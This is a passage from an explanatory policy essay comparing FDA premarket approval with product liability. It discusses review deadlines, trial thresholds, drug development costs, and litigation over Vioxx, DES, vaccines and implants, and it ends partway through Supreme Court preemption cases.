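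Carpenter admitted some mistakes but said that the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the original study, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. If the deadlines caused the whole difference, they account for about nine drugs with serious problems over thirteen years.

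A larger study by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 showed that deadlines changed when the agency approved drugs. Once the six-month deadline was in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals did not cluster this way before 1992. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were about three times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were nearly seven times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the deadlines left reviewers too little time to settle the label and plan for known risks.

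Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. However, Downing's study also found more safety events among drugs approved close to a deadline.

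The evidence for a deadline effect is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, it would be a reason to give reviewers more staff, or a little more time for hard cases. It would not show that fast review in general is dangerous, because drugs that the FDA approved well before the deadline were in the safer group.

### How much risk of error is right?

The usual 2.5% threshold, a useless drug's chance of passing a trial, is a convention, and regulators apply it to mild and deadly diseases alike. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would minimize the expected harm to patients from both errors. In simplified form, they minimized:

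½ × (N × h × a) + ½ × (N × s × b) + harm during the trial

Here N is the number of people with the disease, a is the chance that a useless drug passes and b is the chance that a good drug fails. The harm per patient from a useless drug's side effects is h, and the harm per patient from going without a good drug is s. The halves come from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not. A larger trial reduces a, b or both, but it exposes more volunteers to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait.

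They set h to 0.07, based on national statistics on injuries from medical treatment. They set s to the severity of the disease on a scale where death is 1, taking existing treatments into account.

| Disease | Severity (s) | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
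| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the optimal false-positive rate for drug trials at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this standard, the FDA is far too strict with pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient with prostate cancer drugs.

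The 28% threshold comes from weighing the harm of approving a useless drug (h) against the harm of rejecting one that works (s). In the model, an agency should approve a drug once the chance that it works exceeds h ÷ (h + s). This cutoff is about 9% for pancreatic cancer, because patients who will soon die lose little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing a good one. It is about 58% for prostate cancer.

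The exact figures depend on the assumption that half of all drugs in such trials work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would be about 8.5%, still more than three times the usual one. The model also assumes that every useless drug has the same side effects, and it leaves out what patients and insurers pay for useless drugs and how companies would respond. With a threshold of 28%, a company could test four useless drugs and expect to get at least one approved, so it would have less reason to drop weak candidates early.

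The FDA is more flexible in practice than a fixed 2.5% suggests, since it accepts surrogate measures and smaller trials for deadly diseases. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign that its programs for urgent drugs relaxed the statistical threshold. Their argument for varying the standard of proof with the severity of the disease seems sound, even if their percentages are not. The argument also applies to epidemics. The economist Casey Mulligan concluded in *Peltzman Revisited* that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

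### What a new drug costs to develop

Published estimates of the cost of developing one new drug range from well under $1 billion to nearly $3 billion. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University put it at $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten large companies. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues found a median of about $1 billion, using the public accounts of mostly smaller firms. A 2025 study by the research organization RAND found a median of about $700 million and a mean of $1.3 billion. The Mercatus Center, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, uses a figure of over $1.1 billion.

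Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Only about one drug in eight that enters human trials reaches the market, so companies have to recover the cost of several failures from each success. Companies also spend money years before they earn any, and economists add the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. This makes up almost half of the Tufts figure. A few very expensive drugs raise the mean far above the median, and large companies may run costlier projects than small ones.

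Developing a drug usually takes more than a decade. In the Tufts data, about eight years passed between the first human trial and approval. The FDA's review accounts for only about one of those years.

The application fee is a small part of the expense of approval. For fiscal year 2027, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and half that for one without. Companies also pay a yearly program fee of $416,857. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that the main application fee fell by 1.7%, although the program's base revenue rose by almost 6% to $1.5 billion. The law authorizing the fees expires on September 30, 2027, and Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes a proposed renewal through fiscal year 2032.

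The application fee for a drug that costs $1 billion to develop is less than half of one percent of that amount. Waiting for approval costs much more. If investors expect a return of 10% a year and the $1 billion has already been spent, a one-year review costs them about $100 million.

Trials are the largest expense that regulation affects, and nobody knows how much drug companies would spend on them without an approval rule. Companies would still want to know whether a drug worked before building a factory for it, and insurers and doctors would demand some evidence. Supplement makers aren't required to run large trials and seldom do, which suggests that drug companies would spend far less without the rule. The comparison with Britain suggests that the 1962 rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug at the time.

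However, regulation cannot be the main reason for the long rise in costs. The number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, both before and after the 1962 amendments and through periods when the FDA became faster. A new drug has to improve on the good ones that already exist, which gets harder as they accumulate. Whatever regulation adds to the cost of trials is not all waste, because it pays for knowledge of which drugs work.

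### Small firms and competitors

The cost of proving that a drug works does not depend much on how many people will buy it. To recover $1 billion, a company must earn $100 from each of 10 million patients, or $100,000 from each of 10,000. The approval requirement therefore most discourages companies from developing drugs for rare diseases. Congress responded in 1983 by offering tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for such drugs.

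Fixed costs also weigh more on small companies, which have fewer products to spread them over and pay more to raise money. The economist L. G. Thomas found in 1990 that research productivity at small American drug firms collapsed after 1962. The largest firms suffered much less and gained sales because fewer new rivals appeared. This fits Stigler's suspicion that regulation can serve established companies, though it does not show that those companies asked for the law.

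Small firms now have ways around the problem. The FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, and approval can even help an unknown company, because doctors will trust the FDA's judgment. Many small companies also raise venture capital and then sell a promising drug to a larger firm that can afford the final trials, though this means the larger firm often ends up owning the product.

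The effect on competition is clearest with generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of Daraprim, a treatment for a parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a tablet. The drug was more than sixty years old and had no patent, but no company had approval to sell a generic version in the United States. The FDA did not approve one until 2020.

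*Peltzman Revisited* found that after Congress renewed the generic-drug fee program in 2017 and barriers to approval fell, significantly more manufacturers entered the market and consumer prices dropped. Mulligan estimated that easier entry for generics also discourages companies from inventing new drugs, since they can expect competition sooner, but that the gain to consumers outweighed this loss. Delay is especially hard to justify for a generic, because doctors already have years of experience with the original and the agency mainly has to check that the copy is the same.

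## How well lawsuits deter and compensate

Relying on lawsuits instead of approval would avoid most of the delay and expense of premarket trials. But lawsuits can compensate victims or deter companies only if injuries lead to claims, and most do not. In 1991 A. Russell Localio and colleagues matched New York hospital records against malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care had filed a claim. Those patients at least knew who had treated them, while someone hurt by a product may not suspect the product at all.

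### Where claims drop out

Victims are more likely to suspect a product if other people's injuries are public knowledge. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let the makers of about 100 kinds of medical device report problems in summaries that it kept out of its public database. It received 5.8 million reports this way. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports of harm accumulated, but that the hidden reports made no difference.

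A victim who suspects the product must prove that it caused her own injury. If a drug multiplies the risk of a heart attack by R, it caused (R − 1) ÷ R of the heart attacks among its users. If R is 1.9, that share is 47%, and a user who has only statistics loses, because she must show that the drug more likely than not caused her heart attack. If R is 2.1, the share is 52%, and every user who had a heart attack could win, including the 48% who would have had one anyway. Texas courts have required roughly a doubling of risk when a plaintiff relies on statistics. Elsewhere, she may be able to make up for a smaller increase in risk with evidence about her own case, such as her age and lack of other risk factors.

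Lawyers for injured people usually work for a share of the award, so they turn away claims that would cost more to prove than they would bring in. William Marler, who represents victims of food poisoning, writes in *Separating the Chaff From the Wheat* that he aims to bring only legitimate claims involving "substantial personal damages".

The victim must also sue in time. States commonly allow two or three years, and some bar any suit filed more than a fixed number of years after the sale, even if nobody could have discovered the injury sooner.

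Finally, the company may have no money left to compensate the people it harmed. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, after surgeons noticed its implants breaking up and patients began to sue. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 suits against DuPont. It won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

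### Contaminated food

Food poisoning is hard to sue over because it is often mild and hard to trace. Listeria, for example, a bacterium that grows in cold meats, may take two to six weeks to make someone ill. Buzby and Frenzen (1999), in *Food Safety and Product Liability*, estimated that fewer than 0.01% of cases led to litigation and that even fewer led to payment.

If a company pays for only one in every 10,000 illnesses it causes, an illness that costs the victim $1,000 costs the company an average of ten cents. To restore the company's incentive to prevent these illnesses, a court would have to use punitive damages to raise the award for the one compensated illness to $10 million.

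The 0.01% figure is rough because nobody knows how many people complain to a restaurant and accept a private payment, according to *Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness* (Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco, 2001). That study, published by the U.S. Department of Agriculture, covers 175 jury trials from 1988 through 1997. Plaintiffs won 55 of them, or 31%. The median award was $25,560, according to the department's magazine, *Amber Waves* (2004). Two awards made up 51% of the $7.3 million total, so the other 53 winners received about $67,000 each on average, before paying their lawyers.

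Plaintiffs did much better when they had evidence about the source of their illness. Those who blamed a particular germ won 42% of the time, and their expected award, counting defeats as zero, was $82,333, compared with $4,554 for the others.

Jury trials are a skewed sample of claims, because perhaps 95% settle out of court and companies presumably settle the strongest ones. Buzby and Frenzen had earlier examined a different set of 294 cases, and the companies paid in 56% of them.

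Later work has found similar results. *Penalties for Foodborne Illness* (Mahdu, Boys and colleagues, 2015) examined 511 jury trials between 1979 and 2014 and found that plaintiffs won about 35% and received a median of $32,264. This is not fully independent confirmation, since the study covers some of the same years as the earlier one.

But health officials have become much better at tracing outbreaks. They can link scattered illnesses to one factory by comparing the DNA of bacteria from patients in different states. This matters because an outbreak can be ruinous for the company responsible. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain infected hundreds of people with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four children died. The chain lost an estimated $160 million in eighteen months. It rebuilt its safety program, and other fast-food companies changed how they handled meat.

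Lawsuits were only part of the pressure on these companies. Customers stayed away, and in 1994 federal officials began treating that strain as an illegal contaminant in ground beef. Liability probably does more to prevent large outbreaks than to prevent the isolated cases that account for most food poisoning.

### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx should have been a much better case for liability, because its maker, Merck, was rich, the injuries were serious, and tens of thousands of people made claims.

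The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. The FDA and Merck did not add the result to the label until April 2002.

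A second trial found that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had run it to show that the drug prevented growths in the colon. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in nearly 2,600 patients, and 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, and most of the lawsuits came afterward.

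In 2005 a Texas jury ordered Merck to pay one widow more than $250 million. A state cap on punitive damages limited her to no more than $26 million (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014, *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*). An appeals court later threw out the award because she had not proved that a blood clot killed her husband. Other plaintiffs also had trouble proving their cases, since the colon trial found that the drug raised risk to about 1.9 times its normal level, just short of double. Merck fought the cases one by one and won most of those that reached a verdict. In November 2007 it agreed to set up a $4.85 billion fund for users who had suffered a heart attack or stroke (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010, *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*).

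If Graham's lower estimate of 88,000 heart attacks is right, the fund came to at most about $55,000 for each, and that assumes none of it went to stroke victims. Federal agencies judging safety rules at the time valued each death prevented at roughly $6 million. At that value, the estimated 38,700 deaths alone were a loss of $232 billion, nearly fifty times the settlement. Merck paid about as much as it had earned from two years of Vioxx sales.

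The lawsuits did uncover evidence that the FDA's review had not. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from the litigation in a 2008 article about two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among a similar number assigned to a placebo. In July, Merck sent the FDA an analysis that used a different method and showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo. Merck denied misleading the agency.

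The litigation also revealed that the published article on the naproxen trial had left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. The FDA already knew about these heart attacks, but doctors who relied on the article did not. FDA reviewers mostly see what a company submits, while a plaintiff's lawyer can demand its internal emails. But the lawyers in the Vioxx cases got such documents only after millions of people had taken the drug.

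### DES and market-share liability

Some injuries appear so late that the victim cannot tell which company to sue. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave DES (diethylstilbestrol), a synthetic estrogen, to several million pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial in Chicago had shown by 1953 that it did not work, but companies did not yet have to prove that their drugs worked. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a rare cancer, usually of the vagina. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy women.

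About one in a thousand of the daughters exposed to DES developed the cancer. These women could show that the drug had caused it, but not which company had made the pills their mothers took. Some two hundred companies had sold DES, most with the same formula, and few families or pharmacies still had records from twenty years before. Under the ordinary rules of proof, all the companies would have escaped liability.

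In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court created what is now called market-share liability, for cases where the plaintiff could not identify which company had made the drug. A daughter could sue a group of companies that had together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company had to pay a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills.

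Suppose DES did $100,000 of harm to each of 1,000 women, and one company sold 30% of the pills. That company probably caused about $30 million of the $100 million in harm. Under the California rule, it pays each woman $30,000, or $30 million in all. Its total payment roughly matches the harm it probably caused, although most of the money goes to women whose mothers took another company's pills. If companies with 20% of the market have since closed, each woman goes without $20,000, because California does not make the surviving companies cover that share.

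New York's highest court went further in 1989, holding companies liable for their share of the national market even if they could prove that they had not made a particular woman's pills. In 1986, the state had given people one year to bring DES claims that had expired before they knew of their injuries. Courts in Illinois, Iowa and several other states rejected market-share liability, and few courts have applied it to other products, which are rarely as interchangeable as DES.

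The rule helped compensate women who would otherwise have received nothing, but it could hardly have made the companies more careful in 1950. For a company that expects to earn 10% a year on its money, $100 million in damages due in thirty years is equivalent to about $5.7 million due now. The companies also could not have foreseen that a court would change the rules of proof.

### How lawsuits drove out vaccine makers

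Liability can also deter too much. In the early 1980s parents began to blame the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), for brain damage. Its makers faced only nine suits from 1978 through 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales in damages, and its production problems in 1984 caused shortages.

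DTP cost almost the same as DT, a vaccine without the pertussis component, until the lawsuits multiplied. By 1986, DTP cost $14.58 more per dose than DT, in 2008 dollars. Philipson and colleagues attribute this difference, about 96% of the price of DTP, to liability.

The vaccine may not have caused the injury, since later studies mostly found no link between it and lasting brain damage. In 2006, researchers tested 14 patients whose brain disease had been blamed on pertussis vaccination and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

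Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Anyone who blames an injury on a covered vaccine must first file a petition with a federal compensation program, which began in 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), the program is "no-fault", and the petition is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer.

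| | Suit against the manufacturer | Vaccine compensation program |
|---|---|---|
| What the injured person must show | A defect or carelessness, and that it caused the injury | That the vaccine caused the injury; the program presumes this for injuries on an official list |
| Who decides | Usually a jury | A "special master" of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims |
| Payment for pain and suffering | Depends on the state and the jury | Up to $250,000 |
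| Who pays the victim's lawyer | Usually the victim, from the award | The program, even for most failed claims |
| Where the money comes from | The company or its insurer | A tax on vaccines, now 75 cents per disease in each dose |

An injured person who is dissatisfied with the outcome of a vaccine compensation claim can still sue the manufacturer, but not for defective design. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act bars such claims.

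After the program took over, the price of DTP vaccine, before tax and adjusted for inflation, fell 34% between 1988 and 1995, while that of DT rose slightly. Philipson and colleagues also looked for signs that weaker liability had made vaccines less safe. Vaccines introduced before the program had about 15 reports of harm per 100,000 doses and later ones had about 9, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak because it compared vaccines for different diseases and used reports that nobody had checked to see whether the vaccine caused the harm.

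The evidence on compensation is stronger. Before the Act, payments to victims averaged about $420,000 in 2008 dollars, and manufacturers spent an estimated $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar a patient received. Through 2009, the program's awards averaged about $1 million, and it paid lawyers about six cents for every dollar that went to patients. The six cents excludes the cost of running the program.

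The program was still operating in 2026, mostly for adults. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counted 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85% of which ended in payment. In 691 cases the government settled without conceding the claim, so a payment does not prove that a vaccine did harm. Payments are also rare compared with the number of vaccinations. The *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the program, lists 193 compensable claims for nearly 130 million doses of DTaP, the successor to DTP, distributed from 2006 through 2024, or about one claim per 670,000 doses.

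No-fault funds can also be restrictive. A separate federal program handles claims over COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency products, with a one-year filing deadline and no payment for pain and suffering. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 1 the program had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2%. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but the strict rules surely account for some of the rejections.

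In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a plan to study vaccine injuries and collect more reports of them. The plan includes a new research clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). More reports could help researchers find rare injuries, but paying for reports will raise their number even if vaccines are no more dangerous than before.

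### Implants, devices and innovation

Vitek's bankruptcy also affected companies that made implants other than jaw implants. DuPont had made only a few thousand dollars from Vitek in all, so after the suits it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other large suppliers also withdrew. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

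Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 through 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products in the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell 36% relative to other devices. It also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad, so patients' fear of implants is unlikely to explain the decline.

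In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices might have caused. They suggest that artificial intelligence could face a similar problem, because many small AI companies also depend on a few large suppliers.

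Suits against device makers themselves did less damage. Galasso and Luo's later study followed 45 leading companies from 1995 through 2020. While a company faced mass litigation over one kind of device, it was about 40% less likely in any year to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that kind. The effect on competitors was half as large. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. The companies filed no fewer patents, and their other products did not suffer.

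Lawsuits can delay companies in fixing problems. Lawyers warn companies against redesigning a device during a lawsuit because the change may suggest that the old design was defective. A typical mass litigation lasts about seven years.

Devices introduced during the litigation appeared safer, though, and those introduced afterward safer still, judging by the share of reported problems that were deaths or injuries. The companies also filed more safety-related patents during the suits. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, and doctors may have avoided using the types of devices under litigation on their sickest patients.

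### When suing the company protects the doctor

Liability for drug companies can also make doctors less cautious. A patient harmed by a drug often sues both the manufacturer and the doctor who prescribed it. The doctor's best defense is to testify that the company's warning was inadequate. The patient's lawyer needs that testimony to win punitive damages from the company, so lawyers often accept little money from doctors in exchange for it.

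Helland and colleagues tested whether this affects prescribing, using insurance records for 1,227 drugs from 1997 through 2007. In that period, six states adopted caps on punitive damages that covered product cases, and two states repealed theirs. The researchers compared changes in prescribing in these states with changes elsewhere. Exposing drug companies to uncapped punitive damages raised prescribing by more than 20% where doctors faced uncapped malpractice damages. It had no significant effect where the law already limited what doctors could owe for pain and suffering. In the version published in 2020, the researchers report that prescribing seems to have fallen in those states.

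Some of the extra drugs may have helped patients, so the number of prescriptions doesn't measure harm. The 20% figure is also uncertain because so few states changed their laws. Malpractice records give some support to the likely explanation, since doctors in states that capped punitive damages paid 13% to 14% more per malpractice case involving a medication error.

### Deterrence is not the same as compensation

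Expected losses make a company more careful, whether or not the money reaches a victim. Jack in the Box lost far more than most food poisoning victims could hope to collect, much of it in lost business. DuPont's $40 million in legal costs drove it out of the implant market, but none of that money compensated the people with broken jaw joints. DuPont was also only a supplier, and no court had found it responsible, so litigation costs are a crude substitute for damages.

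The vaccine program, by contrast, compensates victims at little expense but gives manufacturers no reason to make safer vaccines, because careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax. The FDA is mostly responsible for making sure vaccines are safe, so the program would be a much riskier model for a product that no regulator had reviewed.

The device study offers the best evidence that lawsuits make products safer, but it covers only improvements made after patients were hurt. It cannot show how many companies tested a product more carefully from the start because they feared a suit. That effect may be large, but DES shows that the prospect of a lawsuit years later can have little influence on a company's decision to sell.

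## Using approval and liability together

American law often applies both approval and liability to the same product, so the maker of an approved drug can still be sued if the drug injures people. Lawsuits can be useful after approval because the FDA judges a drug on evidence from a few thousand patients, while the company keeps learning about it as long as it is on sale. They are wasteful if the regulator already requires everything a careful company would do, because the threat of a suit then adds legal costs, which buyers pay through higher prices, without making the drug safer.

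### A lower standard, backed by lawsuits

In a model published in 1984, Shavell showed how the two controls can share the work. As in his comparison of the two, each company knows how much harm, h, it could do, but the regulator has to set one standard of care, s, for everyone. A company that faces both controls spends the following amount on care:

the larger of s and x(h)

Here x(h) is the amount a company would spend under the threat of damages alone. The standard makes the safer companies spend at least s, and liability leads the more dangerous ones to spend more than s.

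In the earlier numerical example, where possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, the best standard without liability requires spending $86.12 on care. Adding liability changes the best standard as follows.

| Each company's assets | Chance of a suit | Best standard | Who spends only what the standard requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
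| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Companies that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All companies |

In the first row, liability leads the most dangerous companies to spend about $89, close to their ideal of $92. The regulator can therefore relax the standard for the safest companies, whose ideal is only $69. In the last row, liability alone would lead even the most dangerous companies to spend only about $80, less than the standard requires, so lawsuits have no effect on care. Shavell's model leaves out legal costs, which would make the suits a net loss unless compensation is valuable in itself.

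### When nobody knows what a court will require

Shavell's result depends on companies that escape suit or cannot pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine the two controls even when every victim sues and every company can pay. Under negligence, a company has to guess where a court will later draw the line between reasonable care and too little. It chooses its level of care, x, to minimize:

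C(x) + R(x) × A(x)

C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm, and R is the chance that a court would find that much care inadequate.

Suppose a company already takes the ideal amount of care, so spending another $10,000 on care would prevent $10,000 of expected harm. The remaining expected harm is $1 million, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find its care inadequate. Preventing the $10,000 of harm therefore saves the company only $5,000 in expected damages.

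The extra care also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent. If it cuts that chance by one percentage point, the company saves another $10,000 and will take more care than it should. But if the company has very little idea what a court will require, the same spending might cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, saving $1,000. The total saving is then $6,000, which is less than the cost, so the company takes too little care.

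A safety standard can correct this second error. Kolstad and colleagues assumed that no court would accept less care than the regulator requires. Suppose the standard rules out the lowest 40% of the levels of care that the company thought a court might require. The chance that a court would find the company's care inadequate rises from 50% to 83%, and the saving from another $10,000 of care rises from $6,000 to $10,000. The company now takes the ideal amount of care, although the regulator requires less.

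When the legal rule is fairly clear, companies are already too careful, and a standard makes matters worse. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as a case of great uncertainty. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) later supplied an assumption the argument needed.

In both models, the best standard to use alongside lawsuits is usually too low to replace them. If lawmakers set such a standard and then bar lawsuits against every company that meets it, companies will do only what it requires.

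### Approval as a stage in learning

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) treats approval as one stage in finding out whether a product does more good than harm. The company pays for tests before sale, and evidence keeps arriving afterward. Everyone sees the results and revises the same estimate of how likely the product is to be good.

The ideal policy has three cutoffs for the chance that a drug is good. For example, the company might give up testing if the chance falls to 20%, start selling if it reaches 80%, and withdraw the drug if it later drops to 40%. In the model, a bad product earns the company as much as a good one, so an unregulated company would start selling at once and never stop. An agency can enforce the approval and withdrawal cutoffs, but the company still decides when to give up testing.

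Whether liability helps depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company:

- If they gain nothing, making the company pay for all the harm it does is enough, and nobody needs to approve the product.
- If they gain a little, a company that needs approval tests doubtful products for too long, because it would profit from approval even if the product were bad. Liability discourages this.
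- If they gain a lot, as with a vaccine that also protects people who have not had it, the company gives up too soon because it receives little of the benefit. Liability would discourage it further, so the model favors protecting it from suits and making approval easier.

Henry and colleagues therefore offer a good reason to protect companies from lawsuits over products they would otherwise neglect. But they assume that test results are public, so their model doesn't cover a company that hides bad results, as plaintiffs accused Merck of doing with Vioxx. Lawsuits may be most useful against such a company.

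### When liability only raises the price

Shielding drug companies from liability can make economic sense even without a gain in innovation. Philipson and colleagues assume that buyers underestimate a drug's dangers. Liability then helps by giving the company a reason to make the drug safer and by raising the price, which discourages overuse. But if the FDA requires more safety than lawsuits would produce and also tells buyers about the risks, liability acts only as a tax on useful drugs, and removing it lowers their price without making them less safe. If the FDA requires less safety than lawsuits would produce, a shield lowers both price and safety, and the net effect could be good or bad.

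Philipson and colleagues drew their evidence from the vaccine compensation program. The price of DTP fell, and prices of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines fell by 22% to 31% from their 1988 peaks, while prices of two vaccines that had drawn few suits held steady or rose. They estimated that by 1995 the lower price of DTP had raised the combined gain to buyers and sellers by 11%. They also noted that companies seldom run more trials than the FDA requires, which suggests that the FDA's requirements are stricter than those imposed by liability.

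That is good evidence about testing before sale, but weaker evidence about how a company behaves when worrying reports arrive later. Philipson and colleagues accept that a shield could reduce safety where lawsuits make up for poor FDA enforcement. The vaccine program also gave injured people another source of money, which a simple shield would not. Estimates for all drugs are too uncertain to settle the matter. In an earlier paper, Philipson and Sun estimated that exempting activities the FDA regulates well would benefit consumers by between $48 billion and $755 billion a year.

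### Six Supreme Court cases

In American courts, whether approval protects a seller from liability depends mainly on preemption, the rule by which federal law overrides state law. Product liability is mostly state law, so preemption can defeat a claim even if the product caused serious harm. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court can infer it when a company could not obey both state and federal law.

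| Case | Product | Did federal law block the claims? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Pacemaker cleared through 510(k) | No | The FDA had only compared it with an older device |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Heart catheter with premarket approval | Yes | A verdict would add to federal requirements |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Brand-name nausea drug | No | The company could have strengthened the warning itself |
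| *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) | Generic stomach drug | Yes | The company had to copy the brand-name label |
| *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) | Brand-name bone drug | Sent back to a lower court | A judge had to decide whether the FDA had refused the warning |
| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | Weed killer | Yes | A cancer warning would differ from the approved label |

### Why device patients usually cannot sue

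The 1976 device law bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through the 510(k) route, where reviewers then spent an average of about 20 hours on each device. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had set no specific requirements for the pacemaker's design that a verdict could contradict.

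Charles Riegel's catheter burst in his coronary artery during surgery. It had full premarket approval, a review that takes the FDA an average of 1,200 hours per application, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief in the case. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) ruled against him 8 to 1, reasoning that approval had fixed the catheter's design and label, and that a jury's finding that either should have been safer would amount to an extra state requirement. FindLaw's *When Does Federal Law Preempt State Law in Tort Cases* notes that the Court had by then also become much more willing to find preemption in general.

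According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling bars claims for strict liability and for negligent design, testing, manufacturing and labeling. Patients can still sue if the company broke a federal requirement, for instance by shipping a device that did not match its approved specifications. This exception is narrow because the Court had already ruled in 2001 that patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA.

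As a result, patients with the riskiest devices usually have the weakest rights to sue. There is some logic to this, because lawsuits are less necessary for protecting patients when the review is demanding. But it is still hard on injured patients, who have no federal compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries.

### Brand-name drugs and their copies

The law on prescription drugs has no clause like the one for devices. When Congress strengthened drug approval in 1962, it preserved state law except where there was a "direct and positive conflict" with the amendments.

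Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her right hand and forearm after an injection of Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan reached an artery and caused gangrene. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection used. A jury found the warning inadequate, and Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6 to 3. An FDA regulation lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterward. For its argument to succeed, Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change.

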